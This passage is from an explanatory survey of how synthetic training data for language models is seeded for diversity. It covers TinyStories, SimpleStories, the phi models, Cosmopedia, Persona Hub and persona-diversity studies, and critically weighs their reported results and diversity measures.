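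| TinyStories, smallest | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories | 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The 28-million-parameter model came close to GPT-4 in grammar but not in creativity. It beat GPT-2 partly because the test consisted of children's stories, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. The small models were less reliable on subjects the stories don't cover. In story prompts, the 28-million-parameter model had a mother say that cows can't fly, but also that people in France speak English. The largest GPT-2 model answered the question about France correctly.

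A model trained on stories this similar could score well by copying them. To check for this, Eldan and Li took 100 training stories, cut each after about 40% and had the models write new endings. Most of these endings shared few two-word runs with the originals, and most of their four- and five-word runs occurred nowhere in the training data. They also trained a model on stories preceded by instructions, leaving out every example that combined a list of required words with a plot summary. A model with 33 million parameters could still follow both instructions at once.

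These checks rule out copied text but not copied plots, as Eldan and Li acknowledge. One of their examples suggests that plots do recur in the training data. In a story they cut short, Tim plays with a noisy laser in the living room near Jen and her doll until she tells him to stop. They then looked for the training story that shared the most two-word runs with the model's new ending, and found one in which Tom blows a noisy horn in the living room near Lila and her doll until she tells him to stop. One pair doesn't show how common such repetition is, but random words probably wouldn't prevent it.

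### Easy to learn, hard to leave

Many researchers attributed the success of TinyStories to its childlike language. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested this by rebuilding the method with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version of the dataset used the children's vocabulary, while the other used words from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, and asked for stories for college-educated adults. A language model rated the children's version 92.7 out of 100 for readability and the GRE version 64.8, slightly below ordinary web text at 68.2.

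Small models learned the adult stories as well as the children's stories. Those trained on the adult version scored above 85 out of 100 for coherence after one pass through the data, while those trained on the children's version needed more passes to reach that score. On adult story beginnings, a 33-million-parameter student model was about as coherent as Llama-3.1-70B, which is roughly two thousand times larger. Student models trained on web text wrote much less coherently than their training data.

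Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that having few distinct n-grams makes text easy for small models to learn. They found a clear correlation, but it comes from comparing two groups of datasets, one of generated stories and articles and the other of web text. The groups also differ in their range of subjects and in how much badly written text they contain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of n-gram diversity.

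The student models became substantially less coherent when a prompt came from a dataset they weren't trained on, even when the two datasets were the adult and children's versions produced by the same method. The only exception was between TinyStories and its children's reconstruction, which are nearly the same kind of text. Low diversity therefore helped the small models write one kind of story but left them poor at other kinds. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't train on a mixture of the datasets, so they didn't test whether more variety would help the models handle other prompts without making the data harder to learn.

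### What the random words didn't change

Researchers who study how language models compute their outputs often use TinyStories because the small models trained on it are easier to analyze. *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025), which announces a successor dataset, quotes a complaint from that field that TinyStories is "very formulaic". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara et al., 2025) reports that the phrase "once upon a time" occurs in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%.

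Random words do little to vary openings such as "Once upon a time", because the generator writes the first few tokens before it has to fit in "decorate", "thunder" or "ancient". A story that starts this way can accommodate any three words, so the most probable opening stays the same even when the prompt changes.

Finke and colleagues replaced the random words with seeds at several levels. Their generator was GPT-4o-mini, and they built each prompt as follows:

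1. A program picks a topic, a theme, a writing style and a narrative feature. An example is a story about secret societies and responsibility, in a lyric style, with inner monologue. The lists contain 48 topics, 63 themes, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, which makes about 1.8 million combinations.
2. Half of the prompts also ask for a grammatical feature, such as relative clauses or the future tense. A third of them specify an author, such as a pedant or a hopeless romantic.
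3. The prompt asks the generator to begin with a certain part of speech (an adjective, adverb, noun or preposition) and a certain letter. The program draws the letters according to their frequency in a reference corpus.
4. The generator writes several stories in one reply, for example twelve stories of two paragraphs each, with the instruction never to start two of them the same way. This costs less per story, and the generator has the earlier stories in view while it writes the later ones.

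The third step limits how often stories open with "Once upon a time". A generator that follows the prompt can use that opening only when the program draws the combination of adverb and the letter o for the first word. Because the seeds now differ from the first word on, Finke and colleagues could sample conservatively. They used temperature 1 and excluded the least likely tokens, those outside the top 90% of the probability mass.

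The result is 2 million English stories (and as many in Japanese), which differ from TinyStories as follows:

| | TinyStories | SimpleStories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 175 | 225 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Most frequent four-word phrase | "once upon a time" | "took a deep breath" |
| Share of stories with that phrase | 59.38% | 7.49% |
| Template rate (six tags, top 100) | 100% | 88.9% |
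| Templates per token | 0.026 | 0.016 |

The SimpleStories texts are longer, so length doesn't explain their lower figures. Multiplying templates per token by average length gives about 4.6 templates per story for TinyStories and 3.6 for SimpleStories. The template rates are less reliable, because Finke and colleagues list the tag sequence of "a little girl named Lily." as present in 100% of TinyStories, but Eldan and Li print a training story about a snowman without that sequence.

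The new dataset has its own formulas. Its 20 most frequent four-word phrases include "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of", "felt the weight of" and "felt a sense of", each in 2% to 4% of the stories. Counting exact phrases splits this one formula into four and makes it look rarer than it is. The forced first letter affects only the beginning of a story, and the generator still uses its usual formulas later on.

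Finke and colleagues also tested whether the generator followed its seeds. They gave 200 stories to a judge, again GPT-4o-mini, with the full list of options. It identified the right topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%, while guessing would be right about 2% to 4% of the time. These figures understate how well the seeds worked, because many options overlap, such as "lost cities" and "lost civilizations". Small classifiers trained on the student models' internal activations also recovered the labels better than the judge did, so the texts contain evidence of the seeds that the judge missed. Still, as one might expect, topic was easier to impose on the generator than style.

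### The stock opening in a model's weights

Finke and colleagues also looked for the effect of the formulas inside student models. They trained two single-layer models with 8 million parameters, one on each dataset, using a type of network simple enough to interpret directly from its weights. If one ignores attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens, such a model reduces to a table with about 10 million entries. Each entry measures how strongly the current token raises or lowers the probability of a particular next token.

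In the TinyStories model, the strongest entry led from the marker that begins a text to the word "once", and the step from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Between 6% and 10% of the model's strongest entries involved stray characters, apparently from encoding errors in the dataset. Nearly all the top entries of the SimpleStories model joined two pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". The only pair of whole words among the paper's examples was "want to".

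This is direct evidence for part of the overlearning account from the first section, since a pattern in the generator's output became the student's strongest association. But predicting "once" at the start of a TinyStories story is correct more than half of the time, and the tables don't show whether learning this association made the model worse at anything else.

### Did variety make the models better?

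Finke and colleagues trained five models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters on SimpleStories and had a GPT model score 200 stories from each. They compared the models with the published TinyStories-33M, which has 68 million parameters including its embeddings (the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry). According to the SimpleStories model card, the largest new model scored 90.8 out of 100 for grammar, 85.7 for coherence, 81.5 for overall quality and 72.5 for originality. It beat the TinyStories model on all four, though only narrowly on grammar.

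The more varied stories may not explain this result, because the two models differ in almost everything else too. The new model has 12 layers instead of 4 and uses the more recent Llama architecture. It also has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens fitted to the stories. The TinyStories model uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

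Finke and colleagues separated some of these factors by training additional models:

| Training data | Architecture | Tokenizer | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories | original | GPT-2 | 68 million |
| TinyStories | Llama | GPT-2 | 65 million |
| SimpleStories | Llama | GPT-2 | 65 million |
| SimpleStories | Llama | custom | 35 million |

The last two rows differ only in the tokenizer and the parameters that come with it. Switching to the custom tokenizer added 26.7 points of coherence and 27.5 points of quality. Subtracting those gains from the scores on the model card leaves about 59 for coherence and 54 for quality, which means that much of the new model's high score does not come from the diversity of its data.

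The second and third rows are the fair comparison, because those models share a tokenizer, architecture family and total size but were trained on different stories. Finke and colleagues plot the scores of this pair but don't give figures for the difference or discuss it. They write that the Llama version of the TinyStories model improves on the original, especially in originality and coherence, but still scores below the SimpleStories model with the custom tokenizer. That last comparison again changes both the data and the tokenizer. They acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't fit a custom tokenizer to TinyStories.

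Even a clear win for SimpleStories in the fair comparison wouldn't show that diversity was the cause, because the datasets differ in other ways. GPT-4o-mini generated SimpleStories, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, and SimpleStories is free of the duplicates and stray characters in TinyStories. Each model also imitates the stories it was trained on, so a judge's preference for GPT-4o-mini's prose would favor the model trained on SimpleStories. A convincing experiment would use the same generator for all the stories and train one model on stories generated from the full set of seeds and another on stories generated from three random words. SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories on nearly every measure, but it remains unproven that this variety made better models.

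### Rare constructions in a corpus of web text

Using words and topics as seeds also leaves sentence structure largely to the generator. This matters if a student model needs to see a rare construction to learn it. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* by training GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text. They measured its grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs covering 67 constructions. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and the model scored below that on nine constructions.

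For each of the nine constructions, Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 1% of the web text with a million synthetic tokens and trained a new model. They seeded each document with a genre, a subgenre and a few words from a list of the 10,000 most common, excluding words like "the" and "of". The prompt also required one sentence with the target construction in an otherwise natural text, such as a news report or a recipe. For comparison, they trained a control model on data with 1% synthetic text that didn't target any construction.

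The table shows percent accuracy on four of the nine constructions, each illustrated with an invented pair, and the average over all nine.

| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | 1% general synthetic text | 1% with the construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the boys Anna likes have ever won. | The boys only Anna likes have ever won. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| It's herself that Anna blamed. | It's herself that blamed Anna. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
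| Each boy is there singing. | There is each boy singing. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| The girl who upset the boys blamed herself. | The girl who upset the boys blamed themselves. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |
| Average of all nine | | 35.3 | 32.3 | 56.6 |

Examples of the missing construction helped in eight of nine cases. General synthetic text didn't help on average, as the control model averaged 74.6% over all 67 constructions, compared with 74.8% for web text alone. This fits the missing-content account, in which a student does badly on what its data leaves out and other kinds of variety don't make up for it, though here the missing content is constructions rather than topics. The control is a weak test of seeding itself, because it added only 1% to a corpus of web text that was already varied, and Renduchintala and Bhatia didn't compare seeded with unseeded synthetic text.

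Some of the individual gains are uncertain. Accuracy on one construction outside the nine rose from 55% to 97% after the researchers added examples of an unrelated type of question, so scores apparently vary a lot between training runs. But in each of the eight successful cases, the model that had received the construction scored higher on it than all ten other models, which is unlikely to be chance. The synthetic sentences also followed the same grammatical pattern as the test sentences, so the student may have learned the pattern without the general rule behind it.

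About 30 examples in 10,000 synthetic tokens raised the model's accuracy on the construction in "It's herself that Anna blamed" from 37.2% to 72.3%. A hundred times as much synthetic data raised it only to 78.9%. Llama-3 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

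## Topic lists and personas as seeds: phi, Cosmopedia and Persona Hub

The random words in TinyStories prompts varied the vocabulary but left the subject of each story to the generator. Eldan and Li then worked with colleagues at Microsoft on phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The prompts for this project also set the subject and the intended reader. The team expected plain requests for a programming textbook to produce repetitive results, even with some variation in the instructions, so they borrowed the idea of putting something random into every prompt from TinyStories.

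### Topics, readers and function names

GPT-3.5 wrote two datasets for phi-1. The larger one, just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, got its variety from constraints on the topic and the target audience. The smaller one has about 180 million tokens of exercises, each a description of a function followed by its code. Its variety came mainly from constraints on the function names.

As a seed, a function name constrains what a model writes much more than a random word does. A story that mentions thunder can be about almost anything, but a function called "valid_guessing_letters" has to identify the letters a player may still guess in a word game.

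Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of how they generated the data and published no diversity scores, so the effect of the seeds has to be guessed from test results. A 350-million-parameter model trained on public code solved 12.2% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Filtering the code for educational value raised this to 17.7%, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20.1%. Fine-tuning the full-size model on the exercises raised its score from 29% to 50.6%. That is a large gain for a small dataset, but the exercises have the same format as the HumanEval tasks, and no comparison changed only the seeds.

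*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge with phi-1.5. Li and colleagues selected 20,000 topics as seeds and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, or a million per topic on average. If a typical text had 1,000 tokens, each topic would need a thousand texts, and a generator given only the topic would get the same prompt a thousand times. They also put samples of web text into the prompts "for diversity", but don't describe how.

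They trained three models with the same architecture, one on filtered web text and code, one on the synthetic data plus phi-1's data, and one on a mixture. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Test | Web only | Synthetic (phi-1.5) | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
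| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

A corpus generated from 20,000 topics can beat filtered web text on several tests and match it on another. This doesn't show that 20,000 topics were enough, or that 2,000 would have been too few. The next section covers experiments that vary the number of topics.

Li and colleagues report one failure that looks like an overlearned pattern. They gave their models a story opening in which it rains in London in mid-July. Early versions ignored the rain and continued the story with basketball in the park. The finished phi-1.5 kept the rain in the story, but they don't identify what fixed the problem.

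### Real documents as seeds in phi-4

By the end of 2024, the phi team was drawing its seeds from text written by people. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, list diversity first among their principles for synthetic data. They define it as covering the subtopics and skills within each domain, and they hold that this requires varied seeds from human sources. They built 50 types of synthetic dataset, each with its own seeds and prompts, for a total of about 400 billion tokens. The seeds came from three kinds of material:

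- **Passages:** They picked out web pages, books and code with educational value, cut them into passages and scored each passage for facts and reasoning.
- **Questions:** They collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. If all the answers agreed, the question was too easy, and if none did, it was too hard or ambiguous. They discarded both kinds.
- **Arguments:** A model looked for chains of reasoning in books, scientific papers and code, and turned the steps into questions with answers.

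The generator then rewrote the passages as exercises, discussions or reasoning tasks, criticized its own drafts and revised them.

When seeds are taken from documents, nobody has to think of the topics, but the seeds can be no broader than the collection they come from. Abdin and colleagues found that their filter for good web pages favored science and technology, so they built a second one to bring in arts, history, travel and entertainment. They also report that minor errors in a seed could severely damage the documents generated from it.

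In their experiments, questions written by people were "substantially more effective" for training than synthetic ones, and rewriting the human questions to get more of them brought smaller gains. The report doesn't say whether the synthetic questions were too similar, too easy or worse in some other way.

Training on synthetic data alone left the clearest gap in factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model also trained on web text. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on competition math and 12.1 points higher on the HumanEval coding test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When they replaced half of the synthetic data with rewritten web pages, the TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points.

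This fits the idea that missing content harms the student model. Its errors cluster on facts that the synthetic texts probably left out, and adding facts from real pages helps. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the synthetic-only model saw each source more than 20 times, so it also had fewer different texts to learn from. Abdin and colleagues responded by keeping web text in the final mixture. Synthetic data made up 40% of phi-4's pretraining tokens, filtered web text 15% and rewritten web pages another 15%.

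### Cosmopedia: seeds crossed with formats and audiences

Microsoft didn't publish the data behind phi-1.5. Hugging Face's *Cosmopedia* (2024) is an open dataset in the same style, with more than 30 million texts and 25 billion tokens, or roughly 830 tokens per text. The generator was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, and it needed more than 10,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The pipeline has four steps:

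1. Collect seeds. Some come from educational sources, including Stanford courses, Khan Academy, the textbook publisher OpenStax and WikiHow. Samples of web pages are the seeds for about 75% of the dataset, according to Analytics India Magazine.
2. Sort the web samples into clusters by topic.
3. Combine each seed with a format, such as a textbook, a blog post, a story or a WikiHow article, and with a target audience.
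4. Generate the texts and remove near-duplicates.

The third step multiplies the number of prompts. As an illustration, take a seed about photosynthesis and ask for a textbook chapter for four different audiences:

| Audience | What the chapter might explain |
| --- | --- |
| Young children | Plants use sunlight to make their own food. |
| High-school students | Carbon dioxide and water become sugar and oxygen. |
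| College students | How the light reactions supply energy to the Calvin cycle |
| Researchers | How to measure the rate at which a leaf takes up carbon dioxide |

Combining the four audiences with three formats (textbook chapter, blog post and WikiHow article) turns one seed into 12 prompts. All 12 texts are about photosynthesis, so they cover no more broad subjects than a single text would. A new audience adds some new content, such as the Calvin cycle, while a new format mostly changes the style.

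At 12 prompts per topic, a list of 20,000 topics like the one for phi-1.5 would yield only 240,000 prompts. To get 30 million texts with one text per prompt, a developer would need 2.5 million seeds, which is too many to write by hand. Web samples are the practical choice because they are available by the million and already differ from one another.

Hugging Face said it wanted Cosmopedia to cover many topics with few duplicates. It looked for duplicates with MinHash, which gives each text a short fingerprint and compares fingerprints to estimate how many words or phrases two texts share. This catches near-copies but not texts on different subjects that share a structure, so a low duplicate rate is weak evidence of stylistic diversity. Hugging Face said the first version had ample room for improvement and that some topics still needed fuller coverage. It later released a second version, which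 also aimed to cover a wide range of topics through varied prompts.

DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, credits phi and Cosmopedia with showing that models under 2 billion parameters trained on a mix of synthetic and ordinary text can beat much larger ones. It also argues that the generator's cost and peculiarities limit this approach, and that rewriting whole web pages, which a later section covers, is better. The next section compares student models trained on Cosmopedia with others trained on different synthetic datasets.

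Other projects have tried different seeds for textbook-style data. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) used prompts with a topic, a subtopic and a list of keywords. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) took an approach closer to that of TinyStories, seeding its textbook chapters with keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a pipeline that retrieves source material for its textbooks from a searchable index of a whole corpus. It reports that organizing the material at the level of the book improves the data, but it used only one training run per condition.

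### A billion personas

Persona Hub seeds prompts with descriptions of a possible writer or reader instead of a topic. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that older kinds of seed provide limited variety, because new examples modeled on existing ones stay close to them, and no one can list every topic at every level of detail outside a narrow field. But almost any request to a language model could come from some particular kind of person, and a short description of that person can be added to almost any prompt.

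They built their collection in three steps:

1. Give a language model a web page and ask who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page from a math textbook might lead to a math teacher.
2. Ask who is close to that persona, and repeat this for six rounds. This is meant to reach people who leave few traces on the web. A nurse at a children's hospital leads to a sick child, and a shelter worker to a beggar.
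3. Remove personas that are too similar, first by their words (with MinHash) and then by their embeddings. In both cases the limit is a similarity of 0.9.

After some filtering for quality, 1,015,863,523 personas remained, and the team at first released 200,000 of them.

A limit of 0.9 is loose for texts this short. One persona in the collection is "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers". Changing the last word to "athletes" leaves 13 shared words out of 15, a similarity of 0.87, so the word filter would keep both. Any description with fewer than 20 different words can pass the filter after a change of one word, apart from small errors in MinHash's estimate, and the average persona has only about ten tokens by the paper's rough figures. The embedding filter therefore has to catch most of the near-duplicates. Ge and colleagues suggest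 lowering its limit to 0.5 when someone needs only a million personas and wants them to be very different.

In their main experiment, they gave GPT-4 about 1.09 million personas, asked for one math problem per persona and had GPT-4o write the solutions. After setting aside 20,000 problems for testing, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the rest. The fine-tuned model solved 64.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the developers' own fine-tuned version, solved 49.6%, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 64.5%. Two math experts checked 200 of the harder synthetic problems and found only seven invalid.

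This was a strong result for a small model in mid-2024, but it doesn't show that the personas were responsible. The student model learned from more than a million solutions by GPT-4o, which scored 76.6%. Ge and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same number of problems generated without personas or from a list of math topics. But accuracy kept rising as they added problems, so the later problems apparently weren't just repeats of the earlier ones.

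Ge and colleagues tested diversity more directly by measuring whether similar personas led to similar problems. More similar personas did lead to more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, the problems written for them mostly had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. They concluded that Persona Hub can ensure diversity even with a billion texts.

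That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Similarities between one-line descriptions and similarities between math problems aren't on a common scale, and the paper gives no figure for pairs of problems written by people. The paper also sampled only 100 pairs of personas at each of several levels of similarity. As the example of hidden duplicates in the section on measures showed, such small samples reveal almost nothing about how often a problem recurs among a million. Embeddings may also reflect the story around a problem more than the math. For example, problems about a baker blending two flours, a chemist diluting an acid and a jeweler melting down two gold alloys can all use the same equation. If GPT-4 could produce only 500 kinds of problem, a billion personas would vary the stories without adding new kinds.

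### Testing what personas add

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) is the best direct test of the diversity claim. It first compares prompts written by people with prompts that a model wrote on behalf of personas. The human prompts came from two public collections, Dolly and No Robots. The synthetic ones came from Persona Hub and from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that uses Persona Hub's personas. All four sets are instructions to a chatbot.

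| | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | BERTScore similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly (human) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |
| More varied if | lower | lower | higher | lower | lower |

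The persona-seeded prompts were less varied on all five measures. Kambhatla and colleagues call them "significantly" less diverse, but they report no significance test. They also don't report the length or number of the prompts, which both affect several of these scores. Still, the gaps are large and all in the same direction, so much of the difference is probably real. The comparison shows that personas didn't make synthetic prompts as varied as human ones, but it doesn't test whether the prompts would have been even more repetitive without personas.

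Their second experiment did include a condition without personas. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 personas from Persona Hub, and made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only its first clause. For example, the PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". Models answered every prompt in the role of every persona, which makes 10,000 answers for each level of detail (the paper gives 100,000), plus 100 answers without a persona. In some conditions the prompt also set a word limit based on the length of the human answer.

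To compute a score, Kambhatla and colleagues assigned a random persona to each prompt, measured the variety of the resulting 100 answers, and averaged the results over 100 such assignments. These are the scores for DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four models:

| | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 |
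| No persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 |
| Coarse persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 |
| Fine persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.09 |
| Fine persona, word limit | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 |

Personas made the wording and sentence structure more varied, and most of the gain came from coarse personas such as "a PR manager". Without a word limit, coarse personas accounted for two-thirds of the fall in the compression ratio and about four-fifths of the fall in the part-of-speech ratio. For Llama-3.3-70B, the compression ratio was 2.71 with either fine or coarse personas and 2.77 with no persona.

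A word limit without a persona improved the scores about as much as a persona without a word limit. The published abstract emphasizes this result, but shorter texts tend to look more varied on these measures, so the comparison may reflect length more than personas.

The figures barely support the abstract's other claim, that personas help larger models in particular. The compression ratio fell by 0.12 in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.14 in the one with 8 billion, more than in either of the large models. DeepSeek-V3 does stand out on self-repetition, which personas reduced in that model but increased in all three Llama models (from 1.89 to 2.50 with fine personas in the 70-billion version). The increase probably comes from answers that introduce different personas with the same wording, since several of the paper's sample answers begin with a phrase like "As a PR manager".

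### New words or new content

These results concern wording, so they don't refute the case for personas. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that they hardly measured content. They did compare DeepSeek-V3's answers for fine and coarse personas and found an average embedding similarity of 0.79. But answers to the same prompt would be similar anyway, and the paper includes no figure for answers without personas for comparison.

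Sample answers to two prompts suggest what the scores may miss. One prompt asks what you would do if aliens had given you the ability to solve any problem on Earth. Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about disease, hunger and the climate. As "an academic", it changed its tone but still wrote about climate change, poverty and disease. The subject changed when the persona was an academic who specializes in historical clothing, and the model proposed ending fast fashion by reviving old techniques such as natural dyeing. But when asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, it put Napa Valley first in all three answers.

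The second experiment may also understate how useful personas are, because each score covers answers to 100 different prompts, which already supply a lot of variety. A developer who wants a million math problems has one prompt and needs the personas to supply nearly all the variety. Kambhatla and colleagues collected 100 persona answers to each prompt but didn't report how varied those answers were.

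These samples of 100 answers also don't show what happens at the scale of a real dataset. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) found that Self-BLEU rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 as a synthetic dataset grew, and attributes this to recurring phrases and patterns. Part of the rise may come from the measure. When Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others at once, as it often does, a phrase is more likely to have a match in a larger dataset, even if the generator is no more repetitive.

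### More personas and more detailed ones

Persona collections have grown further since 2024. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, each with up to 1,290 attributes. The number of records means little, since 33 yes-or-no attributes allow 8.6 billion combinations. It matters more whether a model acts on the attributes. In 400 controlled trials, the simulated people correctly showed or withheld the assigned behavior 91.5% of the time. The project also offers a selection of one million personas, about the size of two other public collections listed in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a paper on simulated buyers.

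*When AI Writes Personas* (2025) found that persona descriptions were lexically diverse, though how diverse depended on the model that wrote them. *DeepPersona* (2025) calls existing personas shallow and generates much more detailed ones. On a personality test, its simulated citizens of various countries came 17% closer to real survey data than citizens simulated by a language model in the ordinary way. This supports using detailed personas to simulate people, but it doesn't contradict Kambhatla and colleagues, who studied whether detail makes text more varied.

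*Persona Generators* (2026) addresses the problem of coverage most directly. Its method writes short, high-level descriptions that vary along chosen axes, then expands each into a full persona. The goal is to span the whole range of possible opinions instead of adding more average people. The method also produces hostile and biased characters that preference tuning normally suppresses, so the paper recommends filtering the descriptions before expanding them, which would deliberately narrow the range again.

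## Varying the number of seed topics in pretraining

Phi-1.5 used 20,000 topics and Persona Hub used a billion personas, but neither team trained a comparison model on fewer seeds to test whether the number mattered. Chen, Waheed and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (October 2024), pretraining models on text generated from either 100,000 or 300,000 topics. They concluded that more topics make a better model, and that a new diversity measure, the LLM cluster score, tracks how well a dataset works for training. Their tables give much better support for varying the style and intended reader of the texts, which they also tried.

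### Seeds from Wikipedia

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a hierarchy of topics and a set of keywords from each Wikipedia page they collected. After removing duplicates, they had 620,000 topics. One is water reclamation and reuse, which falls under wastewater treatment, within the chemical engineering branch of engineering. Its keywords include biosolids, greywater and heavy metals removal.

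The basic prompt, called Topic, gave GPT-4o a topic, its subtopics and the keywords. GPT-4o had to write three to five textbook passages of increasing detail, guided by whichever keywords suited them, followed by a multiple-choice question with a step-by-step explanation of the answer. The texts average about 500 tokens. The keywords steer each text toward specific content, but errors in the keyword list carry over into the text. One published sample, about introductory programming courses, gives "API 817, 721, 628, 556, and 759" as examples of software interfaces. The numbers are meaningless there and probably came from a faulty keyword list.

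For pretraining, they mixed the synthetic text with 34 billion tokens of real text (web pages, code and math in a 4:1:1 ratio). They trained models with 350 million parameters (350M) on 50 billion tokens and models with 1.4 billion parameters (1.4B) on 150 billion. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on two public instruction collections, Alpaca and FLANv2. The scores below are average percent accuracy on eight tests, which cover school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and everyday reasoning (SIQA, PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and COPA).

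The seeds came from Wikipedia, which was also part of the real text, so a topic left out of the synthetic data was still in the training data. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether missing content harms the student. Most of the eight tests also cover everyday situations rather than specialized topics such as wastewater treatment.

### How the LLM cluster score works

The LLM cluster score has a language model do the sorting that k-means does with embeddings. It takes five steps:

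1. Draw five texts at random. Ask the model for three to five attributes and three to five ratings, each from 1 to 5, that would help to sort such texts. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Have the model merge the most frequent suggestions into a short list of criteria. The published examples include subject domain, narrative structure, temporal relevance and information density.
3. Draw ten texts at random (K = 10) and have the model sort them into groups by these criteria, with a reason for each group.
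4. Give the groups and the reasons to the model again and have it accept or reject each group. A text that is alone in its group passes automatically.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of N = 5,000 rounds. In each round, divide the number of groups C by the number of texts per group S, and average the results:

score = (1/N) Σ C_i / S_i.

Groups usually differ in size, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how to get a single S from them. S is most naturally read as the average size, K/C, which makes the ratio C²/K. Ten texts sorted into six groups then score 36/10 = 3.6. In their tests of the method, they report a score of 3.99, which corresponds to about six groups in every ten texts.

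The score depends heavily on K, as their figures for four sample sizes show. The last column gives √(K × score), the number of groups that the score implies under this reading.

| Texts per round (K) | Score | Implied number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.12 ± 0.14 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.99 ± 0.05 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 3.48 ± 0.29 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 3.13 ± 0.46 | 7.9 |

As the number of texts (K) increases, the number of groups rises, as expected, and the score falls. The highest possible score is K, when every text has its own group, but the average score at K = 5 is slightly above 5. Although the excess is within the error margin, an average of correctly computed scores can't exceed the maximum. Either the model put some texts into two groups or the calculation differs from the published formula. Chen and colleagues chose K = 10 because its scores varied least.

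The cluster score also depends on the judge model and the prompts. It ranged from 3.76 to 3.99 across four judge models, and fell to 2.67 when the researchers wrote the criteria by hand and skipped the verification step. Cluster scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge, prompts and K.

The verification step doesn't look very reliable in the published example. The model rejected a group containing a text on the Earth's magnetism and one on viral RNA because the subjects were too distinct. It then accepted a group of texts on data management, materials for devices and environmental journalism, on the grounds that all three deal with practical applications.

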